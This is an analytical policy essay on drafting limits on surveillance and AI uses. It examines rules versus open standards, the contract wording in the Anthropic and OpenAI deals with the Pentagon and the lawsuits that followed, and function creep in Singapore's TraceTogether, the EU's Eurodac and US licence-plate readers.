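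A Canadian case shows how much these rules depend on a clear purpose. In 1996 Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, bought truck trailers for about C$120 million and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary, which gave it large tax deductions. The tax authority invoked Canada's general anti-avoidance rule, but in 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada sided with the company. The government had to show that the deal defeated the purpose of the specific provisions the company had used, and a lack of economic substance was not enough on its own. Parliament amended the rule in 2024 so that a significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse, and added a penalty. A city that bans a surveillance technique without recording why would have the same difficulty showing that a substitute defeats the ban's purpose.

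### Precise rules and open standards

The 3 km/s line is a precise rule, and "functional equivalent" is an open standard. They differ in who bears the burden of uncertainty, and when.

| | Precise rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | People know the answer in advance | People may learn the answer only from a court |
| Cost of compliance | Low, if they can measure the quantity | Higher, because they may need studies and legal advice |
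| Cost of disputes | Low until somebody contests a term or finds a gap | High, because each case needs its own evidence |
| Ease of checking | Good, if inspectors can observe the quantity | Poor, if only the operator has the data |
| Unforeseen substitutes | Usually misses them | Can reach them |

The total cost of either is roughly

*C = v × F + n × c*

where *F* is the cost of writing it, *v* the number of times officials have to write it, *n* the number of cases and *c* the cost of deciding each one. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow made the basic argument in 1992. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are better for situations that recur often.

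Suppose a rule takes 500 working days to write and 1 day to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 days to write and 9 to apply. The rule requires less total work after 50 cases. If new products force officials to write the rule four times while the standard stays the same, the rule requires less total work only after about 240 cases. This invented example illustrates why fast-changing technology favours standards even when a rule would be clearer.

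A drafter can also combine a broad test with precise rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses an open definition for the ban and precise lists for inspections. The 1997 agreements automatically exempted slower interceptors and left faster ones to case-by-case judgment. An AI rule could likewise exempt software that only transcribes calls or schedules patrols, and apply a broader test to everything else.

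### What carries over to software

A missile's design stays the same between inspections unless somebody rebuilds it, and its tests are visible from a distance. A software vendor, however, can add a function overnight and switch it on for one customer, and testing it may leave only a file on the vendor's server. General-purpose AI models add another problem, because a language model can rank suspects when a user asks it to, even if nobody built it for that.

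A ban on any system "capable of" the restricted function would cover almost every general-purpose model. Article VI of the ABM Treaty forbade *giving* a system the capability, which is better wording for an AI rule. It would cover configuring a model for the restricted task, connecting it to the necessary data or testing how well it does the task. An "even once" clause would then apply to any such test, if the rule requires vendors and users to keep test records and show them to an inspector.

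Quantity also has to be measured differently for software, because copying a program costs nothing. Inspectors can instead check how many people a system searches for, how many searches staff run and how long they keep the results. If police may use facial recognition only to find missing children, a watch list of 30 faces fits that purpose and a list of 30,000 probably doesn't. Auditors could also use a list of known products, like the chemical schedules, to decide where to look first, without limiting the ban to those products.

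The Colorado mine case suggests that a rule's text should say who bears the burden of proof. In that case outsiders could at least sample the river, but they usually can't obtain the logs of an agency's AI system. EPA expects operators to judge first whether they need a permit, which works only if somebody can check their answer. An AI rule could require the agency to show that its system does not produce the restricted result, and treat missing logs as a failure to do so.

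A restriction also needs to define which updates trigger a review. During the Senate's 1972 debate on the ABM Treaty, the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, proposed a threshold for air-defence tests of 2 km/s for target speed and 40 km for interception altitude. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials later treated a test beyond those figures as a reason for further review, not as a violation. For software, the trigger could be an update that adds a data source, a new kind of output or a link to another system, while correcting a spelling mistake on a menu would not need review.

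The tax test of purpose carries over less well. Veritone's stated reason for Track, that cameras often miss the face, has nothing to do with bans and might be enough to pass such a test. EPA treats intent as irrelevant to whether a discharge needs a permit. A surveillance rule could do the same, since tracking people by their backpacks is no less intrusive when the software has a second use.

An open standard can be unfair to someone who could not have known that it applied. The unfairness matters little if the consequence is an audit or an order to stop, but it matters much more if an officer could go to prison. A drafter could reserve criminal penalties for the named function and use the standard only to require approval, with a right to ask in advance for an opinion on whether it applies.

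Such a clause might read: "An agency needs approval for any system that uses roughly similar means to reach a result this rule forbids, whatever the technique. The agency must keep records that show whether a system does this, and must check again after any update that adds a data source, a type of output or a connection to another system." This would cover the arrest list and probably the points spreadsheet that produces the same ten names, but not the program that transcribes emergency calls. Drafters who want to allow the spreadsheet would have to list it as an exception.

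## Restricting a customer by contract: AI companies and the Pentagon

A legislature can back a restriction with penalties and inspections, but a company that sells AI has only its contract, and the customer has to agree to the wording. In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated limits on how the US military could use their language models. Both wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, but they chose very different wording. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI and barred Anthropic from its systems.

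### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under looser terms than those for the public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

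In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them as well. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier, or perhaps he would use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the two restrictions.

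Anthropic refused. Its chief executive gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, because the law allows it. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models make too many mistakes to power them, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

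Anthropic's wording also has gaps. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely", so a weapon that fires unless an operator stops it might not count. Software that ranks targets for an officer certainly doesn't count, and Claude's reported role in choosing targets in Iran broke neither limit. The wording doesn't define how many people must be watched for surveillance to be "mass", so following one journalist is probably allowed, and following 500 protesters is open to argument.

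Anthropic also would not have known about a breach of the limits unless somebody told it. The California court found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or block a use, and it had no access to the risk scores that the government version of Claude recorded.

### OpenAI's clause on weapons

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's decision against Anthropic and published extracts the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract first allows the military to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then states the restrictions.

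The weapons clause bars the military from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Both quoted phrases narrow the ban.

- *"Independently"* leaves out a model that proposes a target for an officer to approve, even if the officer takes two seconds.
- *"Autonomous weapons"* leaves out a model that picks targets for piloted aircraft or artillery. The clause goes on to cover "other high-stakes decisions", but only those that already need a human's approval under the same rules.
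- *"Requires human control"* makes the ban depend on some other rule. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security law expert, argues that no act of Congress deals specifically with autonomous weapons and that only department policy does.

The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which sets a flexible standard of "appropriate" human judgment. A department lawyer could conclude that no rule requires human *control* of a particular weapon, and the clause would then forbid nothing.

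OpenAI replied that nobody should judge the clause alone. It was confident that the contract, existing law, its safety filters and its choice of hosting would together prevent its models from powering autonomous weapons.

### Fixing the law on the day of signing

If a restriction is defined by the customer's own policies, the customer can change the restriction by changing those policies. OpenAI responded that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department could not loosen the limits by rewriting a directive.

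The published text supports this only in part. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The phrases "Department policy requires human control" and "all lawful purposes" have no date. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said the company meant the law applicable at signing. An expert consulted by Astral Codex Ten considered that a highly unusual reading. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also saw nothing in the published extracts to stop the policies from changing.

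The parties could have settled the matter by attaching the rules to the contract as they stood and adding that later changes count only if they are stricter. But even then, the rules would have permitted everything the law allowed on the day of signing, including buying Americans' data.

### Purchased data and the surveillance clauses

The first published version barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", so almost any constraint would have taken monitoring outside the ban. For example, the ban would not have covered an analyst with a stated foreign intelligence purpose and a limit of 10,000 names a day. Axios' *Scoop* noted that the phrase "private information" would also have left the Pentagon free to analyse location, browsing and financial records from data brokers.

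The Defense Intelligence Agency has already bought access to Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Mulligan had told a questioner that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse commercial data at scale, but a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the Pentagon's collection of such data.

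AI matters here because labour used to be the main obstacle. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to build a profile of one person from purchased records. A million profiles would take two million hours, or more than 1,000 people working for a year. If a model needs ten seconds per profile, 100 copies running in parallel would finish in a little over a day. The law treats both projects alike. Amodei told CBS that such analysis "was just never useful before the era of AI". The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology argued in a court brief supporting Anthropic that existing law does not adequately protect people from it.

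After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the department agreed on additional wording, which the company published on 2 March. It bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data.

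This was a real improvement. It explicitly mentions the use of purchased data, and it omits the words "unconstrained" and "mass". On its face, it protects a single American whom the military decides to follow, which Anthropic's limit does not.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are weaker. Agencies that tap foreign communications also pick up Americans' messages, and the government regards this "incidental" collection as lawful because Americans are not the target. A model that searched those messages for foreign contacts could compile a great deal of information about Americans, while its operators could truthfully deny intending to watch them. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, used a similar word in 2013. When a senator asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans, he answered no, and then "not wittingly". Leaked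 documents soon showed that it routinely did.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers from federal and commercial databases as "surveillance". Anthropic partly funds a political group Carson co-founded, so he is not a neutral critic, but the published clauses do not define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring".

OpenAI answered that the department shared its commitment and considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. It also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That affirmation is not among the published clauses, and Carson did not believe it was in the contract. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, said the company was serious about its red lines and was "not looking for loopholes".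 His assurance is evidence of how OpenAI reads the clause, but the department will apply it.

The table compares the two companies' published wording on five possible uses. The entries are readings of the text, which no court has interpreted.

| Use | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's clauses, with the March addition |
|---|---|---|
| A model ranks targets and an officer approves each | Allowed | Allowed |
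| A cloud model picks targets and drones strike without approval | Barred | Barred only where a rule requires human control |
| A model profiles a million Americans from purchased records | Barred | Barred, if this counts as deliberate monitoring |
| A model follows one American through purchased records | Probably allowed | Probably barred |
| A model searches foreign intercepts that include Americans' messages | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

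Mulligan argued that critics could not both distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts and believe that Anthropic's contractual limits would have held. She was right about enforcement, since a customer determined to break a contract in secret can do so under either wording. But a ban on unapproved strikes requires someone to establish whether a person approved the strike, while "all lawful purposes" requires someone to decide what the law permits, which the customer's own lawyers usually do first.

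### Limits built into deployment

OpenAI's better argument was that it did not depend on the contract's wording alone. It kept the models on cloud servers, ran its own "safety stack" (filters that check how people use the model) and placed engineers and researchers with security clearances alongside the military's users. The company said this would let it independently verify that nobody crossed the red lines. Anthropic had no comparable way to see how the military used Claude.

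Cloud hosting was also OpenAI's main defence on weapons. The company argued that fully autonomous weapons need "edge" deployment, meaning software that runs on the device itself, and its contract did not provide for that.

A model that runs only in the cloud can still choose targets for an autonomous weapon. For example, a drone could film a road and send the pictures to a server, where the model would pick a truck to hit and send back its position. The drone would then fly there and explode without a human having approved the target. Astral Codex Ten and The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* both raised this objection, and it is correct. Cloud hosting does rule out some weapons. A drone needs its software on board if it must work while an enemy jams its radio link, or react faster than a message can travel to a server and back. But a delay of a few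 seconds usually doesn't matter when the target is a parked truck.

In the second design, a cloud model studies satellite pictures and sends out a list of coordinates every hour, and aircrews bomb them. The design uses no drones or autonomous weapons, and the crews supply whatever human approval the rules require. If they bomb everything on the list, the model has chosen the targets, as the ranking software did in the police agency. Where the model is hosted makes no difference, because its output is a short text that anyone can use with any weapon.

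A filter that checks only the request and the reply also cannot detect whether the model is directing weapons "independently", because a request to rank forty vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will study the answer or a program will act on it. Filters suit the surveillance limit better. Someone could split a million profiles into a million requests that each look harmless, but the provider's logs would show the total.

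Cleared staff could supply some of the missing context, because they can see how the department uses the model's answers. But the department has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, so a few engineers will see only a small part of that use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that Hegseth would have the final authority over how the Pentagon used the technology. OpenAI says it could end the contract if it discovered a violation.

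It is also unclear whether the filters may block lawful uses. If they may, they are the strongest protection in the agreement, because they don't depend on the department's lawyers. Astral Codex Ten found it strange that OpenAI had not published the clause granting this power, because the department had insisted that suppliers not restrict lawful use.

### The contract documents

More of the contract documents became public in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. They cover deals worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, along with later amendments. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 allows the company's engineers to work in combat commands, which supports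 OpenAI's account of staff involvement. The amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, but the government redacted all of its text. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section.

A second article, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract version numbered P00003 that called for OpenAI models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they should seldom turn down a request. That would conflict with a safety stack meant to block forbidden uses, at least if requests blocked by its filters count as refusals.

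OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract did not include it. Several facts cast doubt on this. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was the executed one, then withdrew the statement within hours and later said that version was not final. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in no "active" contract, which leaves open whether an earlier signed version had it.

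The corresponding passage in the 27 February version is redacted, so outsiders can't settle the matter. The documents at least show that the department wanted models that rarely refuse, and that the public can verify little about a restriction that exists only in a secret contract.

### Should a supplier limit the military?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his view, those decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

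This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company rarely knows the secret facts behind an operation. If four suppliers each write their own limits, an officer may find that one system allows an order that another forbids. Some critics of the Pentagon share the concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations were making determinations in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

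Anthropic replied that its limits covered only "high-level usage areas" (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*) and that operational decisions belong to the military. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any other role. But Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting helps explain the department's alarm. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line.

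If that account is right, the exception was a drafting mistake, because a ban that the supplier can lift by telephone involves the supplier in decisions during an operation. Under a fixed ban, a commander knows in advance what the tool may be used for. It is safer to write exceptions into the contract and require a report to the supplier after one is used.

Even so, the government's argument mostly supports buying from somebody else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The government went further than that. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and Anthropic went to court.

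### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the department had used two different laws to exclude it.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | A procurement law that Congress drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
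| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |
| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and that the department tested each new model before using it. It also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since Michael had emailed Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

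In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit read the newer law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's view that the law does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the department could not be expected to keep using old ones. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" required deception and that the law did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between giving in and being treated as a security threat.

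Filters that a supplier runs and updates give it much more power to interrupt the military's work than a purely contractual limit does. Under the majority's reasoning, if "manipulate" covers a supplier that openly restricts its product, OpenAI's technical safeguards could expose it to the same designation should the department ever object to them. The court did not rule on that question.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and the exclusion remained in force.

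### Restrictions that their authors can withdraw

A company can also restrict itself without a contract, but it can then drop the restriction without anyone's consent, because nobody else is a party to the promise. Google once pledged not to use its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. The wording was fairly narrow, since a program that sorts drone footage could have a principal purpose other than injury. Google dropped the pledge altogether in 2025, the same year it signed its Pentagon deal. OpenAI had deleted its own ban on "military and warfare" uses the year before.

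A contract is harder to change, since both sides have to agree, but how long its terms last still depends on how much the customer needs the product. Because other suppliers were available, the department could press Anthropic to drop terms that the department had accepted for more than a year. It soon reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified networks.

A supplier with enough bargaining power could ask for a clause like this: "The customer may not use the system to choose people or objects for attack unless a person first examines the evidence for each one. This applies wherever the system runs and whatever weapon is used. The customer may not use the system to compile profiles of people in the country without a court's permission, however it obtained the data. Both limits apply even where the law would allow the use. A change takes effect 90 days after the parties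 publish it."

This restriction would cover the server-guided drone, the hourly list of coordinates and the data broker's records. It would need an exception for shipboard defences against incoming missiles, which leave no time for a person to study evidence. The Pentagon would almost certainly reject the restriction because it forbids lawful uses, which Hegseth refused to accept from Anthropic. Congress would have to impose any limit that binds the department whichever model it buys.

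## Stopping permitted systems from drifting into restricted uses

A restriction can bind the right people and cover the right systems when it takes effect, then weaken as a permitted system gains data, features or users. Three systems have long enough records to trace this: Singapore's contact-tracing app, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, and US police licence-plate cameras. Only the cameras rely heavily on AI, but the same safeguards could apply to any system that collects data for one purpose.

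### TraceTogether

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. It used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby and stored the encrypted records on the phone for 25 days. When a user tested positive for COVID-19, the health ministry collected the records to find people who might have caught it. In *TraceTogether Programme*, a June 2020 reply to questions in Parliament, the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said, "This data is only used for contact tracing."

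He was wrong, because Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and no law exempted TraceTogether. Police used this power once to seek TraceTogether data, over a murder in May 2020. Tan (2021) says in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bull* that they got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, reports that in late October 2020 a member of the public asked the minister whether he was sure that police would not use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him about Section 20 and the earlier request. He began discussions with cabinet colleagues but made no announcement. Meanwhile, the government wanted at least 70 per cent of the population to join before it relaxed pandemic rules further, and the country reportedly reached that figure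 on 21 December.

The public learned of the police power on 4 January 2021, when a junior minister confirmed it in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (Tan, 2021). In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (2021), the opposition leader, Pritam Singh, told Parliament that some people suspected the government of withholding the information until enough users had joined. The dates are compatible with that suspicion but don't prove it. Balakrishnan explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that he "had not thought of" the code.

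In February 2021 Parliament passed a law that limited use of the data to contact tracing, with an exception for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a statement from the digital ministry, explains that these limits apply even where another law would allow other uses. An official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

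The government shut the system down in 2024 and deleted the data, except for records from the 2020 murder case, which police will keep indefinitely. Balakrishnan had told Parliament in 2021 that data from investigations would be deleted once court proceedings ended. The ministry, MDDI, explains in *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) that someone may challenge the conviction or sentence many years later, and police may then have to disclose the data. That is a fair reason, but it means the government changed a second promise.

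Police access was a loophole, not function creep, by Koops's definition, because the power of access existed from the first day. The retention of the murder data is closer to function creep, although the government announced it.

### Eurodac

Eurodac is an EU database that helps governments work out which country must handle an asylum claim. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (Council of the European Union, 2000) allowed governments to process its data "only" for this purpose. The system began operating in 2003.

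In 2005 the European Commission suggested that police might search Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, in exceptional cases, and it proposed police access in 2009 and again in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected in *EURODAC* (2012) that the Commission had not shown why police needed access. Its head, Peter Hustinx, argued that data should not acquire a damaging new use "just because the data has already been collected". Legislators adopted the proposal anyway, and police access began in July 2015. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) expanded the system again and has applied since June 2026.

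| | 2000 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | One | Ten, including immigration control, visa checks, child protection and police work |
| Minimum age | 14 | 6 |
| Main data | Fingerprints, sex, reference number | Also facial images, names and copies of identity documents |
| Storage for people caught crossing the border irregularly | Two years | Five years |
| Police searches | None | By fingerprint, face or personal details, for terrorism and other serious crimes |

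Unlike Singapore's government, the EU made every change openly, by legislation. The drafters of the 2024 law described police access as a "further development to the original purpose". But the people in the database had little say, because they had to give fingerprints to apply for asylum. The prints stayed on file for ten years, so one taken in 2006, when the law allowed no police searches, could still be there when the searches began.

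In its proposal, as reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission argued that police could already consult many national databases on EU citizens but had no effective way to exchange information on asylum seekers. The EDPS replied that a fingerprint from a crime scene could now identify an asylum seeker when it could not identify most other people. Both points are true, but the EDPS's matters more here because Eurodac holds the prints of people nobody suspects of a crime.

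### Licence-plate readers

An automated licence-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and stores the time and place. It also immediately checks each plate against "hotlists" of vehicles that police want to find (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*). Flock Safety, a leading US supplier, first sold its cameras to private communities and then to police, according to Techdirt's critical blog series *Flock stories*. The usual argument for buying them was that they would catch car thieves and wanted criminals.

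The cameras then gained new uses, though they changed little themselves. Departments opened their records to other forces, so an officer could search cameras in distant states. Flock added a search that accepts descriptions in ordinary words. Like Veritone's Track, it can find a vehicle without its identifying number. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had run searches on behalf of federal immigration agents. By August 2026, police in more than 2,300 departments were assisting Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Giaritelli (2026) reported in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* that this help could include Flock data.

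City councils had often approved the cameras, but the later changes usually came through software updates, sharing settings and requests between officers, none of which needs a vote. The immigration searches became known because researchers obtained an Illinois police department's search logs through a records request. In October 2026 House Democrats asked ICE to explain how it uses plate data, according to *Congress Presses ICE Over Unchecked ALPR Surveillance* (2026) by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against the cameras.

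Personal misuse is a separate problem because it breaks the rules, whereas an officer who searches a plate database on behalf of an immigration agent may be complying with every rule the town has. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers searching plate databases without authorisation, often to follow wives or former partners.

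### What pushes a system beyond its purpose

| Driver | Example |
|---|---|
| Data already on file | The EU opened existing asylum records to police instead of building a new database |
| Connection to other databases | A new hotlist changes what every plate camera looks for |
| Software updates | Eurodac added face comparison, and Flock added searches in ordinary words |
| A crisis | Singapore put its 2021 bill through Parliament under an urgent procedure, during the pandemic |
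| Exceptions that widen | A 2024 change lets police search Eurodac even after finding a match elsewhere |

The drivers reinforce one another. The Eurodac records would have been less useful to police without a way to search them by name, and a plate hotlist is of little use until many towns share their cameras. Each new use also costs less than the last. Once a town has paid for the cameras, searching the records for a new purpose costs almost nothing, while a council starting from scratch would have to argue for a budget.

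### Purpose limits in law

A purpose limit lists what people may use a system for and forbids the rest. Balakrishnan's promise was not a purpose limit, because an ordinary statute overrode it. The 2021 law was much stronger because it took priority over the police's general powers, so Singh's party voted for it even though he preferred to allow only contact tracing.

Several members of Parliament wanted police to use the data for more offences, such as sexual molestation. The government agreed that the data would help, but kept the list at seven categories.

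A vaguely worded purpose limit can still permit restricted uses. Missouri's governor issued rules in autumn 2026 that require officers to state a "legitimate purpose" for each licence plate search. The rules exclude stalking an ex-wife, but an officer helping with a deportation could argue that the purpose is legitimate. A purpose limit also needs a penalty. A San Jose officer looked up a woman for his cousin, whom she had accused of domestic violence. The officer lost his job but faced no charges, partly because California's law on unauthorised searches doesn't cover plate data.

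In Europe, the word "only" restricted how authorities used Eurodac, but it did not stop legislators from replacing that wording when they wanted different rules. A clause in an ordinary law cannot prevent such a change and can only ensure that it requires a new law.

### Deletion deadlines

Deleting data early leaves less for anyone to repurpose. The number of records on file is roughly

*N = r × T*

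where *r* is the number of records a system collects per day and *T* is the number of days it keeps them. If a town's cameras read 20,000 plates a day, a 30-day limit like Missouri's leaves about 600,000 records on file. Wyoming lawmakers considered a limit of three minutes for plates with no link to an investigation or offence, which would leave about 42.

With such a short deadline, police could no longer check which cars had passed a shop when its owner reported a burglary the next morning. A three-minute limit also would not stop police from adding a list of people whom immigration agents want, because a camera compares plates with a hotlist immediately. A drafter who wants to prevent that use has to restrict the lists as well.

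TraceTogether's 25-day limit sharply reduced the data police could request, and the government eventually deleted the rest, though outsiders could not verify this. A columnist at Techgoondu (2024), a Singaporean technology site, praised the deletion but suggested an audit to confirm it. An audit would also have to cover copies, since a deletion deadline on a town's own server does not remove records that another agency has already downloaded.

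### Votes and expiry dates

Requiring an elected body to approve each new use forces officials to explain it in public. In Eurodac's case, ten years passed between the Commission's first suggestion and the first police searches, and the law now includes several conditions that the EDPS had requested. The vote gave opponents time and a text to criticise, but it did not stop the expansion.

Approval works only if the people voting know what they are approving. In April 2026, a council member in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, asked Flock whether its system could show where a vehicle had been over time. The company's information security chief answered that it did not create a "pattern or heat map" of a person's movements. Marlow and Stanley (2026) called this untrue in *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*, written for the ACLU, which opposes the contracts. A council can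 avoid depending on either side by having its own staff try the product before the vote and making the vendor's answers part of the contract.

A power with an expiry date ends unless somebody acts to keep it. Part 7 of Singapore's pandemic law, which allowed public health restrictions, had a fixed end date, and Parliament extended it in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Part 11, on contact-tracing data, ended only when a minister judged that the system was no longer needed. The government told people in February 2023 that they could uninstall the contact-tracing app (Mothership, 2023), but the minister's end date was 5 January 2024.

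The virus was still spreading and each of the three renewals gave members a debate, so the renewals don't show that the fixed date failed. The larger risk is that renewal becomes routine. A drafter can require a report on how often officials used the power and what it achieved, so that legislators can judge whether to renew it.

### Logs and limits on searches

A search log records who searched, when, for what and why. Its best result so far is the disclosure of the immigration searches, which a town's residents could not have seen any other way. But reading a log takes work. If auditors check a random 5 per cent of searches, and an officer looks up a former partner three times, there is about a 14 per cent chance that they read at least one of those searches. After 20 searches, the chance is 64 per cent. Even if they read one, the recorded reason may be only "investigation".

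Bluffton, South Carolina, does more than most towns. It has civilian audits, software that flags unusual searches and a public website. DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out that none of this covers the outside agencies that search the town's cameras. The town could end that access or allow it only to agencies that accept its audits. Duffy's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that Flock introduced auditing controls in August 2026. These are too new to have a track record.

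Technical limits take effect before a search instead of after it. Under a strict limit in the original Eurodac, the central database blocked a person's record once a country recognised them as a refugee and returned "no match" to any query, so even an official who ignored the law would have learned nothing. TraceTogether collected no GPS locations, so police who obtained a phone's records could learn whom its owner had been near but not where.

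The limits on police searches of Eurodac are procedural. An officer must have a specific case and reasonable grounds to expect that the search will help substantially, and must normally search national fingerprint databases first. A separate verifying authority checks the request. The EDPS had asked for an independent authority or, preferably, a judge, but the law lets the verifier belong to the same organisation as the officer. The law also forbids systematic comparisons, so police cannot check fingerprints from every unsolved crime against the asylum records.

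The 2024 law weakened the requirement to search elsewhere first by letting police skip it if a shared EU identity database indicates that Eurodac holds the person's data. This saves time, but it also shows how connecting two databases can remove a safeguard that depended on keeping them apart.

### When a change makes a new system

Another approach is to require new approval once a system has changed enough. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider foresaw and covered in the initial assessment don't count. This exemption is sensible for software that keeps learning, but it gives providers a reason to describe their planned changes broadly. The rule is untested because the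 high-risk duties have not started.

The threshold should apply to the total change since the version officials approved, not to the change since the previous version. Suppose a rule requires review when an update increases the number of searchable records by more than 10 per cent. Ten updates of 8 per cent each would never trigger a review, but together they would more than double the number of records.

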